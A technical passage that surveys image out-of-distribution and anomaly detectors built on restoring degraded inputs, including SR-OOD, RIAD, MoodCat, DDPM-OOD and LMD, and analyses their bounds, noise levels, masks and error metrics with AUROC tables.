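$$\|x - g(f(x))\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|\delta_z\| + \|\delta_x\| .$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $g$ is the generator, and $\delta_z$ and $\delta_x$ are the errors in the code and in the output. The Lipschitz constant $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ is the largest factor by which $g$ can stretch the distance between two codes. The paper argues that $\mathrm{Lip}(g)$ and $\delta_x$ are constant because the generator is fixed, so the way to get larger errors on OOD images is to increase the code error $\delta_z$. The degradation and style mixing are meant to do this.

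The bound was derived for a different kind of network. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, studied networks such as Glow, in which $g$ is the exact inverse of $f$. In exact arithmetic, the code $z = f(x)$ gives back $x = g(z)$ with no error at all. A computer rounds its numbers, so it actually inverts $z + \delta_z$ and then adds a further rounding error $\delta_x$. The triangle inequality and the definition of the Lipschitz constant give

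$$\|x - g(z+\delta_z) - \delta_x\| \le \|g(z) - g(z+\delta_z)\| + \|\delta_x\| \le \mathrm{Lip}(g)\,\|\delta_z\| + \|\delta_x\| .$$

This bound is correct, but it only limits how large the error can get. Take a generator that turns the code $(z_1, z_2)$ into the two-pixel image $(z_1, 0.1 z_2)$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. If an ID image has a code error of (1, 0), its image error is 1. If an OOD image has a code error of (0, 5), the bound rises to 5, but the image error is only 0.5, half the ID image's. Ruling this out would require a lower limit on how much the generator stretches distances, which Sun and colleagues don't give. The degradation also adds code error to ID images, so it matters whether it adds more to OOD images, which the bound doesn't show.

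The derivation also assumes that some code reproduces the image exactly, but a face generator may have no such code for a horse. Even the best code then leaves an error, which has to be counted in $\delta_x$, so $\delta_x$ is larger for horses than for faces and isn't constant.

This gap is a better argument for SR-OOD than the bound is. A restorer can't get closer to the horse than the closest image its generator can produce, so the pixel error has a minimum. (Neither this minimum nor the bound applies directly to LPIPS, which SR-OOD uses for scoring.) But the same minimum exists when the generator reconstructs an undamaged image, so it gives no reason to damage the image first. Consistent with this, SR-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.970 with reconstruction and 0.967 with inpainting when CelebA was ID and CIFAR-10 was OOD. The minimum depends on the range of images the generator can produce.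 Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a known search method can find codes from which a generator produces OOD images, but they set this case aside as deliberately constructed.

Sun and colleagues took the bound from *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022), which used it to detect OOD images by Glow's rounding errors. Osada and colleagues base their argument on the local Lipschitz constant, which measures the stretching only near a given image. If ID images lie on a thin surface, the density changes abruptly next to it, so the constant should be large there and rounding errors should grow. They warn that this mechanism isn't guaranteed to work for a variational autoencoder, which doesn't learn an invertible map. SR-OOD's encoder and generator aren't exact inverses either.

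Even in invertible networks, reconstruction error doesn't always rise on OOD images. Behrmann and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean error of 0.000063 on CIFAR-10 and 0.000055 on SVHN. Residual Flow, a more stable invertible network, had a mean error of 0.029 on CIFAR-10 but 0.0072 on Gaussian noise. On other data, Glow did fail as the argument predicts, with infinite error on every image of random noise and on 37 percent of a set of texture photographs.

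Osada and colleagues' results are similarly uneven. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the rounding error alone gave an average AUROC of 0.949. With TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) as ID, the AUROC against CelebA was 0.467. They raised this to 0.956 with a penalty that shifts a code before inverting it. The shift grows with the difference between the code's length and the typical length of ID codes.

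### Error Reduction: comparing the repair with the damage

Degradation removes more detail from some images than from others. Shrinking a photograph and enlarging it again barely changes a picture of a blank wall, but removes much of the detail from one of a crowded street. The raw restoration error therefore depends on both how much detail was lost and how well the restorer recovered it. To separate the two, Zeng and Liu (2023), in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection by restoring lossy inputs with variational autoencoder*, measure how much of the damage the restorer repairs.

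They shrink each CIFAR-10 image by a factor of 4 and enlarge it again without smoothing, which leaves visible blocks. A variational autoencoder learns to turn the blocky images back into the originals. For a test image, they subtract the error that remains after restoration from the error that the degradation caused:

$$E(x) = e(x, T(x)) - e(x, R(T(x))) .$$

More familiar images have higher values of this quantity, so the OOD score is its negative. Zeng and Liu reason that the degradation makes all images, and therefore their codes, more alike. The decoder has learned the regularities of the ID images and restores every image in their style, which should help it restore ID images more than OOD images.

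But $E$ can't exceed the original damage, so an image that loses more can have a higher $E$. For example, if the restorer recovers 4 of the 10 units an ID image loses and 6 of the 30 units an OOD image loses, $E$ is 4 for the ID image and 6 for the OOD image. The OOD image looks more familiar even though the restorer repaired a fifth of its damage, compared with two fifths for the ID image.

Zeng and Liu compensate by adding $\lambda\,(L(x) - L(T(x)))$, where $L$ is a complexity estimate from a PNG compressor and $\lambda$ is a weight. A plain image has little complexity to lose, so its total stays low. Detection was worst with $\lambda = 0$, so part of the performance comes from a measurement that doesn't involve the restorer. The correction helps when OOD images are plainer than the ID images and hurts when they are more complex. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the AUROC was 0.954 against SVHN but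 0.654 against LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and towers.

In their experiments with other degradations, more damage improved detection only up to a point. Averaged over seven OOD datasets, the AUROC was 0.844 when they shrank the images by a factor of 2, 0.886 at 4, 0.846 at 8 and 0.780 at 16. Shrinking a CIFAR-10 image by a factor of 16 leaves four pixels, too few to restore even an ID image. The type of damage also mattered. The AUROC was 0.696 with smooth (bilinear) enlargement and 0.865 with three quarters of the image masked.

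Zeng and Liu also took a variational autoencoder trained on plain reconstruction, froze its encoder and retrained only its decoder to restore damaged images. The average AUROC was 0.872, almost as high as with full training, compared with 0.523 without the retraining. So the decoder had to learn restoration, but an encoder trained only on reconstruction worked nearly as well as one trained on restoration. This counts against the hypothesis of Sun and colleagues that reconstruction teaches the encoder the wrong features, although the test used small images and a much simpler network than theirs.

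### RIAD: hiding every part in turn

In factory inspection, the anomaly is often a scratch or dent on an otherwise normal product. Zavrtanik, Kristan and Skočaj (2021), in *Reconstruction by inpainting for visual anomaly detection*, observe that a network is far less likely to reproduce a defect accurately if it never receives the defect's pixels. Since nobody knows in advance where the defect is, their method, RIAD, hides every part of the image at some point.

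RIAD divides the image into square cells and randomly assigns each cell to one of several sets. It blacks out one set, and a U-Net (an encoder-decoder network with long skip connections) fills the gaps using the remaining cells. After repeating this for every set, RIAD combines the filled cells into a complete image, so every pixel is predicted without access to its original value. It then compares the edges and brightness changes in this image with those in the original to map where they differ. *RIAD PyTorch*, a public implementation, uses masks with more than one cell size.

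Small defects disappear in this process because the surrounding cells are normal, but larger ones can survive. If a stain covers many cells, the neighbours of a hidden cell are stained too, and the network may simply continue the stain. *Inpainting Transformer for Anomaly Detection* (Pirnay and Chai, 2021) addresses this by letting the network use a larger surrounding area. It divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and restores each one from the other 48 patches in a seven-by-seven window. The network is a transformer, which can relate distant patches directly.

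They tested it on MVTec AD, a dataset of photographs of 15 kinds of manufactured objects and materials. The average AUROC for finding defective images was 0.950, compared with 0.917 for RIAD. The wider view wasn't always better. The AUROC rose from 0.845 to 0.957 for screws but fell from 0.819 to 0.703 for cables.

Like ARNet, this detector corrects for parts that are always hard to restore. Pirnay and Chai subtract the average difference map of the normal training images from the test image's difference map. They then square the result, so a region that is restored unusually well also raises the score. With a one-sided error, such a region would count as especially normal.

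Hiding one set of cells at a time requires several passes through the network. *Reconstruction from edge image combined with color and gradient difference* (2022) avoids this by restoring the whole picture at once from an image of its edges. Other researchers use inpainting to examine particular parts of an image, and choose the masks by hand. *Analyzing Atypical Local Features in Museum Artifacts using Generative Image Inpainting* (2026) adapts an image generator to artefacts from all regions but one, then masks individual parts of an artefact and uses the generator to fill them in. The "unexpectedness score" is the LPIPS distance between the result and the original.

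### Telling the restorer what the image should show

All of these restorers fill the gap using only the damaged image. MoodCat, the detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking* (Yang, Gao and Xu, 2022), also gives the restorer information about what the image is supposed to show. It requires the developer to have labelled ID images and a classifier trained on them, which is much more than SR-OOD or RIAD requires.

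MoodCat masks between 10 and 30 percent of the image at random. An encoder extracts low-level features from the rest, and a decoder combines them with a class label to produce a complete new image. The label is the true one during training and the classifier's prediction at test time. If the classifier correctly labels an image of a stop sign, the new image should resemble the original. If it mislabels a car as a stop sign, the decoder will produce something more like a stop sign, which won't match the original image.

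MoodCat detects the mismatch mainly with a second classifier, which receives both images and the label, and partly with LPIPS and a similar perceptual distance. Yang and colleagues train this classifier without OOD images, using an image generated from the true label as an example of a match and one generated from a wrong label as an example of a mismatch. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the classifier alone reached an AUROC of 0.891, while LPIPS alone reached 0.739.

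The full detector reached an AUROC of 0.896 on this near-OOD test, but only 0.636 without the label. Masking contributed far less. In a separate comparison, random masks raised the AUROC to 0.918, from 0.908 for a version that masked nothing in training or testing. MoodCat compares images by what they show, but it gets most of that ability from the labels and very little from having to fill in the masked parts.

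## How are diffusion models used as restorers?

A restorer such as ARNet is trained to undo one kind of damage, so a developer has to retrain it to try another. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise. It can restore an image from any amount of noise or fill in a hole of any shape, so the developer can choose $T$ after training.

### Adding noise and removing it

Most detectors of this type build on the model of Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, or DDPM for short. Its forward process takes an image $x_0$ and adds a little Gaussian noise to every pixel value in each of 1,000 steps, while shrinking the values slightly, until practically nothing of the image remains. This process involves no learning. A sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, so a single formula gives the noisy image at any step $t$:

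$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. With the settings of Ho and colleagues, the weight of the image, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, is about 0.72 at step 250, 0.28 at step 500 and 0.006 at step 1,000.

Each training step picks an image and a random $t$, makes $x_t$, and gives the network both $x_t$ and $t$. The network predicts the noise $\epsilon$, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. A prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ of the noise is also a prediction of the image, because the formula can be solved for $x_0$:

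$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

For a pixel with value 0.8, an image weight of 0.8, a noise weight of 0.6 and noise of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.64 + 0.30 = 0.94. If the network predicts the noise correctly, the estimated pixel value is (0.94 − 0.30)/0.8 = 0.8. If it predicts noise of 0.3, the estimate is (0.94 − 0.18)/0.8 = 0.95.

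Under heavy noise, many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$, so a one-step estimate is a blurry average of them. The model therefore denoises in small steps. At each step it removes some of the noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and passes the result to the network again with a lower $t$. Starting from pure noise produces a new image that resembles the training images, while starting from a noisy version of a given image produces a restoration of that image.

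### The noise level as a bottleneck

A denoising autoencoder works in much the same way as a diffusion network. Dieleman (2022), in *Diffusion models are autoencoders*, points out two differences. The diffusion network takes $t$ as an extra input, so one set of weights can handle every noise level, and it does not need a narrow bottleneck.

Graham, Nachev and colleagues realised in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) that noise can replace an autoencoder's narrow code. With an autoencoder, the developer must choose a code length that suits the data before training. In a diffusion model, the amount of information left in $x_t$ plays the same role, but the developer sets it at test time by choosing $t$, and can try many values with the same network.

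Noise hides small features before large ones. Dieleman attributes this to averaging, in an argument he admits is "handwavy". Suppose the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging 100 pixels reduces this to 0.1, while averaging four reduces it only to 0.5. A patch 0.3 brighter than its surroundings therefore stands out from the noise if it covers 100 pixels but not if it covers four. By the same reasoning, a face that fills the picture stays visible under noise that would hide a distant face.

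Heavy noise can change what an image shows while preserving some of its local features, although Ho and colleagues reported that only large-scale features survive at large $t$. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) measured this in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*. They added noise to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and restored them with a diffusion model trained without the labels. Then they compared a classifier's responses to each original and its restoration at different layers. At about half the maximum number of steps, the similarity in the classifier's output dropped sharply, which means that the restoration usually showed a different kind of object. Similarity in the early layers, which respond to local features, declined gradually and was by then higher than similarity in the output. In one case, a leopard came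 back as a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots. In another, a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the headlights.

An OOD image may keep some low-level features, such as colours and textures, even under noise heavy enough to destroy its subject. An ID image may be restored as a different ID object. Both effects make the restoration error from heavy noise harder to interpret.

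### DDPM-OOD: restoring from 100 noise levels

DDPM-OOD, the detector of Graham and colleagues, adds noise to the test image at 100 levels, from $t = 10$ to $t = 1{,}000$, and restores the image once from each. It then measures the distance between each restoration and the original with both mean squared error and LPIPS, which gives 200 numbers per image.

These numbers aren't comparable as they stand, since errors from heavy noise are large for every image. Graham and colleagues therefore standardise each one against held-out ID images and average the results:

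$$S(x) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{t} \sum_{d} \frac{d(\hat{x}_t, x) - \mu_{d,t}}{\sigma_{d,t}} .$$

$N$ is the number of noise levels, $\hat{x}_t$ is the restoration from level $t$, and $\mu_{d,t}$ and $\sigma_{d,t}$ are the mean and standard deviation of distance $d$ at that level over the ID images. Suppose there are three levels and one distance, with ID means of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30 and standard deviations of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.10. A test image with errors of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.30 has standardised errors of 2, 3 and 0, which average to a score of 1.67. Its raw average error is only 11 percent above the ID average, because the heaviest noise level contributes most of both averages.

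With a model trained on SVHN, Graham and colleagues saw which noise levels separate house numbers from images in other datasets. House numbers still resembled the originals when restored from $t$ between 500 and 600. Images from other datasets began to look different at about $t = 100$ and were almost unrecognisable by $t = 400$. Above roughly $t = 700$, the outputs bore little resemblance to the inputs for both house numbers and other images.

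The table compares DDPM-OOD with a plain autoencoder and with a diffusion model that restores from $t = 250$ only. The averages cover all 15 pairs that Graham and colleagues tested, including some not shown in the table.

| ID | OOD | Autoencoder | One level, squared error | 100 levels, squared error | 100 levels, squared error and LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.032 | 0.378 | 0.402 | 0.979 |
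| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.753 | 0.602 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.421 | 0.802 | 0.863 | 0.990 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.027 | 0.673 | 0.775 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CelebA upside down | 0.532 | 0.781 | 0.865 | 0.933 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Average of 15 pairs | | 0.540 | 0.668 | 0.717 | 0.795 |

Using a range of noise levels adds only about five points to the average, although Graham and colleagues present it as the main advance. Adding LPIPS contributes another eight, and accounts for nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With squared error alone, the method still ranks most of SVHN's house numbers as more familiar than CIFAR-10's own photographs, even when it uses the full range of noise levels.

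The upside-down faces are a useful test because turning a picture upside down leaves its colours and smoothness unchanged. An AUROC of 0.933 means the model has learned which way up a face goes. The same test on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no common layout, gave 0.632. Mirror images of CelebA faces scored 0.503, as expected, since a mirrored face is still an ordinary face.

On medical images of at least 64 by 64 pixels, with each of six kinds of scan serving in turn as ID, the AUROC was always at least 0.993. This test is easy because the kinds of scan, such as hand X-rays and head CTs, look very different from one another. Graham, Pinaya and colleagues (2023) later extended the method to three-dimensional scans in *Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models*. Their model adds and removes noise in a compressed code of each scan instead of in the scan itself,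 which keeps the computation manageable.

### Filling holes without retraining

A diffusion model can also restore an image with a hole in it, even without training on such images. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) explain in *RePaint* that this works because each backward step depends only on the current noisy image. The developer can therefore overwrite part of that image between steps, provided that the new pixels carry the right amount of noise. This is easy for the visible pixels because the original is known and the forward formula gives its noisy version at any noise level.

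The procedure starts from pure noise over the whole picture. At each step, the network removes a little noise everywhere. The procedure then discards the result for the visible pixels and puts in the original pixels with noise for the new level:

$$x_{t-1} = M \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{visible}} + (1 - M) \odot x_{t-1}^{\text{denoised}} .$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the image is visible and 0 in the hole. The network fills the hole gradually. At each step, the visible pixels are as noisy as the filling, and the network uses both to make its next prediction. The procedure does not depend on the shape of the mask. *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Rout, Parulekar and colleagues, 2023) proves for a simplified linear model that diffusion inpainting generalises to unseen masks without retraining.

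But the filled-in regions often match their surroundings only in texture. In an example from Lugmayr and colleagues, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the dog's hair but didn't belong there. They attribute this to the way noisy versions of the visible pixels are produced, which doesn't depend on what the network has already put in the hole. Later steps can't correct the mismatch because each one changes the image less than the last. Their remedy, RePaint, repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it again, which gives the network more chances to make the filling fit the rest of the image. The benefit levels off at about ten repetitions.

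### Lift, Map, Detect

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, turned this procedure into a detector called Lift, Map, Detect (LMD). The name refers to the surface on which, by the manifold assumption, images of one kind lie. Masking lifts an image off its surface, and a diffusion model trained on faces maps it onto the surface of faces. A face should land near where it started, while a fire hydrant should land far away. (The hydrant at the start of this article is their example.)

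LMD divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid and hides half the squares in a checkerboard pattern. It fills the hidden squares using the plain procedure, without RePaint's repetitions, and measures the LPIPS distance between the result and the original. It makes ten attempts, switching which half is hidden each time, and uses the median distance as the OOD score.

On a CIFAR-10 image, each hidden square is only 4 by 4 pixels and has visible neighbours on its sides. Filling it is a fairly local task, for which matching the texture may be enough. Liu and colleagues compared this mask with several others:

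| Mask | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | MNIST vs KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating checkerboard, 4 by 4 | 0.594 | 0.987 | 0.923 |
| Alternating checkerboard, 8 by 8 | 0.607 | 0.992 | 0.984 |
| Alternating checkerboard, 16 by 16 | 0.597 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Same 8 by 8 checkerboard every time | 0.601 | 0.990 | 0.974 |
| Random half of an 8 by 8 grid | 0.591 | 0.990 | 0.912 |
| Square in the centre | 0.570 | 0.978 | 0.479 |

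The choice of mask matters little when the ID images are CIFAR-10 photographs, but it matters a great deal for MNIST against KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), where the AUROC ranges from 0.997 to below chance. The centre mask's AUROC is 0.479 in the paper's table but 0.444 in its text. This mask covers only a quarter of the picture, compared with half for a checkerboard, but it hides the middle of the digit in one piece, and the few strokes left visible may fit several digits. The hidden area alone is therefore a poor guide to a mask's difficulty, which depends on what can be inferred from the visible part.

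Across 12 dataset pairs, LMD had an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.651 for a plain autoencoder. The gain is largest where the autoencoder's score is inverted. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, for instance, the AUROC rises from 0.025 to 0.992. When the two datasets are swapped, the autoencoder does better, with 0.981 to LMD's 0.914. On the near-OOD test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, LMD reaches only 0.607.

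Liu and colleagues also tested larger images, 256 by 256 pixels, with faces from CelebA-HQ as ID and ImageNet photographs as OOD. They used a model trained on FFHQ, another face dataset, because the available CelebA-HQ model had been trained on the whole dataset and might have memorised the test images. With one attempt per image, the 8 by 8 checkerboard reached an AUROC of 0.991.

This is an impressive result for a model trained on neither dataset, but the test was small and easy. It used 100 images from each dataset, and almost any ImageNet photograph differs from a portrait in layout as well as subject. The 4 by 4 checkerboard and the centre mask did slightly better, though with so few images a difference of a few thousandths could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger holes suit faces because faces have similar structures. The model can fill in a hidden nose well, and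 when it puts face-like features in the middle of another object, the error is obvious.

### Too little damage and too much

With only slight damage, the remaining pixels almost determine the missing ones, and OOD images come back nearly as well as ID images.

At the other extreme, if the mask covers the whole image, the model has no information about the input and generates a random ID image. If the ID images are varied, as in CIFAR-10, the input may be a frog and the output a truck. The error is then large even though both images are ID and the model has worked correctly. If the ID images are all aligned faces, the output is a different face, but its eyes and mouth are in roughly the same places as the input's, so the error is smaller. A detector for faces can therefore damage its inputs more heavily than one for CIFAR-10.

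Between these extremes, there should be a range of noise levels at which a model trained on ID images can still restore them well but can't do the same for OOD images. This range depends on the data. When Graham and colleagues restored images from a single noise level and scored them by squared error, moving from $t = 250$ to $t = 500$ raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.378 to 0.510, but lowered it for SVHN against CelebA from 0.942 to 0.799. They expect the range to shift towards heavier noise in larger images, where each feature covers more pixels.

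Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they look for a lesion in an otherwise normal scan. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), noise at $t = 50$ gave the most accurate restorations of healthy scans but an AUROC of only 0.435. With $t$ at 250 or more, the AUROC rose to as much as 0.638, but the model also changed healthy tissue, which led to false detections. *Synomaly Noise and Multi-Stage Diffusion* (2024) describes the same trade-off and tries to avoid it by adding artificial anomalies along with the noise during training, so that the model learns to replace them with healthy tissue. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection in medical images* (2023) reports that independent noise on each pixel works poorly for brain scans, and that adjusting the noise's coarseness and strength improves both denoising autoencoders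 and diffusion models.

*SCOPED* (2025) is a detector that derives a different OOD signal from a diffusion model. It chooses its noise level without OOD images, by measuring how much image signal remains relative to the noise in ID images. This gave $t = 300$ for its image experiments. DDPM-OOD avoids choosing a level by using the whole range. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies the same idea to the states and actions of a learning agent rather than to images, and draws several noise levels at random because each acts as a different bottleneck.

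Including every noise level lowers accuracy somewhat on some dataset pairs and raises it a lot on others. When Graham and colleagues left out all levels above $t = 400$, the AUROC for SVHN against upside-down SVHN rose from 0.582 to 0.636. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA it fell from 0.685 to 0.505, and leaving out only the levels above 800 already lowered it to 0.625. It is surprising that the highest levels help, because restorations from such heavy noise hardly depend on the input. They probably help because the error compares the input with what is more or less a random ID image, so it is larger for inputs that differ from ID images in general. This difference is useful for detection but has nothing to do with how well the model restores the input.

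### Why one restoration is not enough

A diffusion model restores an image by sampling at random from the images that are plausible under the model. If a hidden patch is equally likely to be black or white given everything visible, even a perfect model gets it wrong half the time. This randomness can give an ID image a large error or an OOD image a small one, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

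Repeating the restoration makes the score depend less on chance. If three attempts on an ID image give distances of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.45, the one poor restoration raises the mean to 0.22 but leaves the median at 0.12. Liu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the median worked better than the mean. When they varied the number of attempts on two dataset pairs, the AUROC rose quickly at first and levelled off at about ten attempts. DDPM-OOD restores an image only once from each noise level, but averaging over 100 levels has a similar effect.

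Restoring images with a diffusion model can take a lot of computation. If the model removes the noise one step at a time, a restoration from $t = 1{,}000$ takes 1,000 passes through the network. LMD's ten attempts per image therefore take 10,000 passes, or about three minutes in a recent measurement by Javid and colleagues. DDPM-OOD's 100 restorations would take 10 + 20 + … + 1,000 = 50,500 passes this way, but Graham and colleagues use a faster sampler that covers the whole range in 100 steps, which reduces the total to 5,050.

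Graham and colleagues could reduce the number of passes further by using fewer noise levels. With 25 levels, the method needed 1,225 passes, and the AUROC fell by 0.6 points on average. With 13 levels, it needed 637 passes, and the AUROC fell by 1.5 points. With only two levels, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA dropped to 0.465, below chance. The steps within one restoration have to run in order, but separate restorations can run in parallel. Even so, Graham and colleagues consider the method better suited to medical imaging, where an answer within minutes may be acceptable, than to self-driving cars.

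## How much depends on the way the error is measured?

A restoration score depends on the distance $d$ as well as on the degradation and the restorer. Sun and colleagues tested how much the distance matters in the super-resolution version of SR-OOD. They trained one restorer on CIFAR-10 and compared its outputs with the originals in three ways:

| OOD dataset | L2 | L2 + LPIPS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
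| SVHN | 0.269 | 0.847 | 0.946 |
| LSUN | 0.706 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| iSUN | 0.785 | 0.874 | 0.842 |
| Texture | 0.380 | 0.858 | 0.927 |

Switching the error measure from L2 to LPIPS raises the average AUROC over the four datasets from 0.535 to 0.919 with the same restorer. With L2, house-number images usually get lower out-of-distribution scores than photographs from CIFAR-10, the in-distribution dataset. LPIPS separates the two with an AUROC of 0.946. The restorer was trained to reduce both distances, so the low AUROC with L2 isn't due to training that ignored pixel error.

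LPIPS alone isn't always the best score. On iSUN, a collection of scene photographs, L2 pixel error already works fairly well, and adding it to LPIPS raises the AUROC from 0.842 to 0.874. On SVHN and Texture, where L2 error tends to be lower for OOD images than for in-distribution ones, adding it makes detection worse. A developer without OOD images can't tell whether adding it would help.

### Why plain images have small pixel errors

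Shrinking an image destroys fine detail, and a smooth image contains little of it. Suppose the degradation replaces each pair of neighbouring pixels with their average, and the restoration copies that average back into both places. The smooth row 0.50, 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 comes back as 0.51, 0.51, 0.55, 0.55, with a total squared error of 0.0004. The busy row 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 comes back as four pixels of 0.5, with a total squared error of 0.36, which is 900 times larger. The error therefore separates smooth images from busy ones even when the restoration method involves no learning.

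A network trained on CIFAR-10 can recover some of the lost detail in fur or leaves, but its error on those images may still be higher than on a smooth digit. Javid and colleagues make the same point about denoising, where an input with a low error is easy to denoise but not necessarily ID.

LPIPS compares features instead of pixels and rescales them to unit length, so a faint pattern counts as much as a strong one. This may matter a great deal for plain images. Suppose a smooth image has the feature vector (0.1, 0) at some position and its restoration has (0, 0.1), while a busy image has (10, 0) and its restoration has (10, 1). The squared difference is 0.02 for the smooth image and 1 for the busy one. After rescaling, the differences are 2 and about 0.01, so the smooth image now has the larger error. Sun and colleagues saw noticeable artefacts in the restored OOD images, and on a plain background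 such artefacts could add little to the L2 error and a lot to LPIPS. They didn't test the rescaling separately, however.

The low L2 result on Texture is harder to explain, because photographs of textures should contain fine detail. Some may show smooth surfaces, or patterns coarse enough to remain after shrinking.

### What the pretrained network contributes

If an SR-OOD score reflects semantics, part of that may come from the pretrained network inside LPIPS rather than from the restoration task. What the network contributes need not be knowledge of object classes, though, since Zhang and colleagues found that deep features matched human similarity judgments well even when the network was trained without labels.

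LPIPS alone isn't enough, because SR-OOD's plain reconstruction version was also scored with LPIPS and reached only 0.700 on SVHN. But switching from reconstruction to super-resolution changes both how much detail each image loses and what the restorer learns.

A cleaner control would keep the degradation and LPIPS but replace the CIFAR-10 restorer with one that isn't specific to CIFAR-10, such as bicubic enlargement or a super-resolution network trained on a broad mix of photographs. Any drop in the AUROC on SVHN from 0.946 would measure how much the restorer's training on CIFAR-10 contributed. A second control would keep the restorer but replace the LPIPS features with those of a network trained only on unlabelled ID images. Sun and colleagues report neither control.

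Liu and colleagues come closer in their tests of LMD, the detector that fills in a checkerboard of hidden squares. They scored its restorations with four distances. One of these, SSIM (the structural similarity index), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and needs no trained network. Another, the SimCLRv2 distance, compares features from a large network trained without labels. The table also includes two of their baselines. One is a plain autoencoder. The other has no restorer and measures how far an image's SimCLRv2 features lie from those of the ID images. The first dataset in each pair is ID.

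| Restorer | Distance | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | KMNIST vs MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Squared error | 0.510 | 0.025 | 0.102 |
| LMD | Squared error | 0.548 | 0.155 | 0.835 |
| LMD | SSIM | 0.624 | 0.329 | 0.922 |
| LMD | LPIPS | 0.607 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| LMD | SimCLRv2 | 0.713 | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| None | SimCLRv2 | 0.806 | 0.888 | 0.582 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, replacing the autoencoder with LMD's restorer raises the AUROC only from 0.025 to 0.155 with squared error as the distance. Switching to LPIPS then raises it to 0.992, so most of LMD's advantage over the autoencoder on this pair appears only after the distance changes. On KMNIST against MNIST, most of the gain comes from the restorer, which raises the AUROC from 0.102 to 0.835 with squared error.

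The last two rows give some evidence about whether the semantics come from the features or from restoration. On the near-OOD test, SimCLRv2 features detect CIFAR-100 better without a restorer (0.806) than with one (0.713). The two detectors use the features differently, so this isn't an exact control, but it gives no sign that restoration adds semantic information beyond what the features already contain. The detector with a restorer does better on the other two pairs, by a large margin on KMNIST against MNIST.

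Using LPIPS for scoring can help even if training never used it. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a network trained on squared error detected OOD images well when scored with LPIPS, and generally less well when scored with squared error. This network's reconstructions were blurry for both ID and OOD images. Training with LPIPS improved the results further.

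### Restoring features instead of pixels

A detector can also reconstruct an image's features instead of its pixels. Zhou uses an autoencoder to reconstruct the feature vector from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained on labelled ID images. This vector leaves out much of the detail that doesn't help identify the class, so the autoencoder has less irrelevant information to reproduce and can use a more compact code.

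The encoder uses a linear layer to turn the feature vector into one number per class, then a softmax to turn these numbers into probabilities. Zhou trains a separate decoder to reverse each step, so neither decoder has to recover everything the encoder loses. The final score combines the two reconstruction errors with the highest class probability. To pass as ID, an image must receive a confident class prediction and have the features that normally go with that prediction.

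Moving to features made detection worse at first. With CIFAR-100 as ID, an existing autoencoder that reconstructed images had an average AUROC of 0.863 over five OOD datasets. When it reconstructed classifier features instead, still scored with L2, the average fell to 0.574, and the AUROC on cropped LSUN images was only 0.075. To correct for the shorter feature vectors of OOD images, Zhou divides the error by the length of the original vector:

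$$d(f, \tilde f) = \frac{\|f - \tilde f\|}{\|f\|} .$$

If an ID vector has length 10 and an error of 2, and an OOD vector has length 2 and an error of 1, L2 gives the ID image the higher OOD score. Dividing each error by the vector's length gives 0.2 and 0.5, which puts the two images in the right order. This change alone raised the average AUROC from 0.574 to 0.965 and the AUROC on cropped LSUN from 0.075 to 0.981. The complete method reached 0.986.

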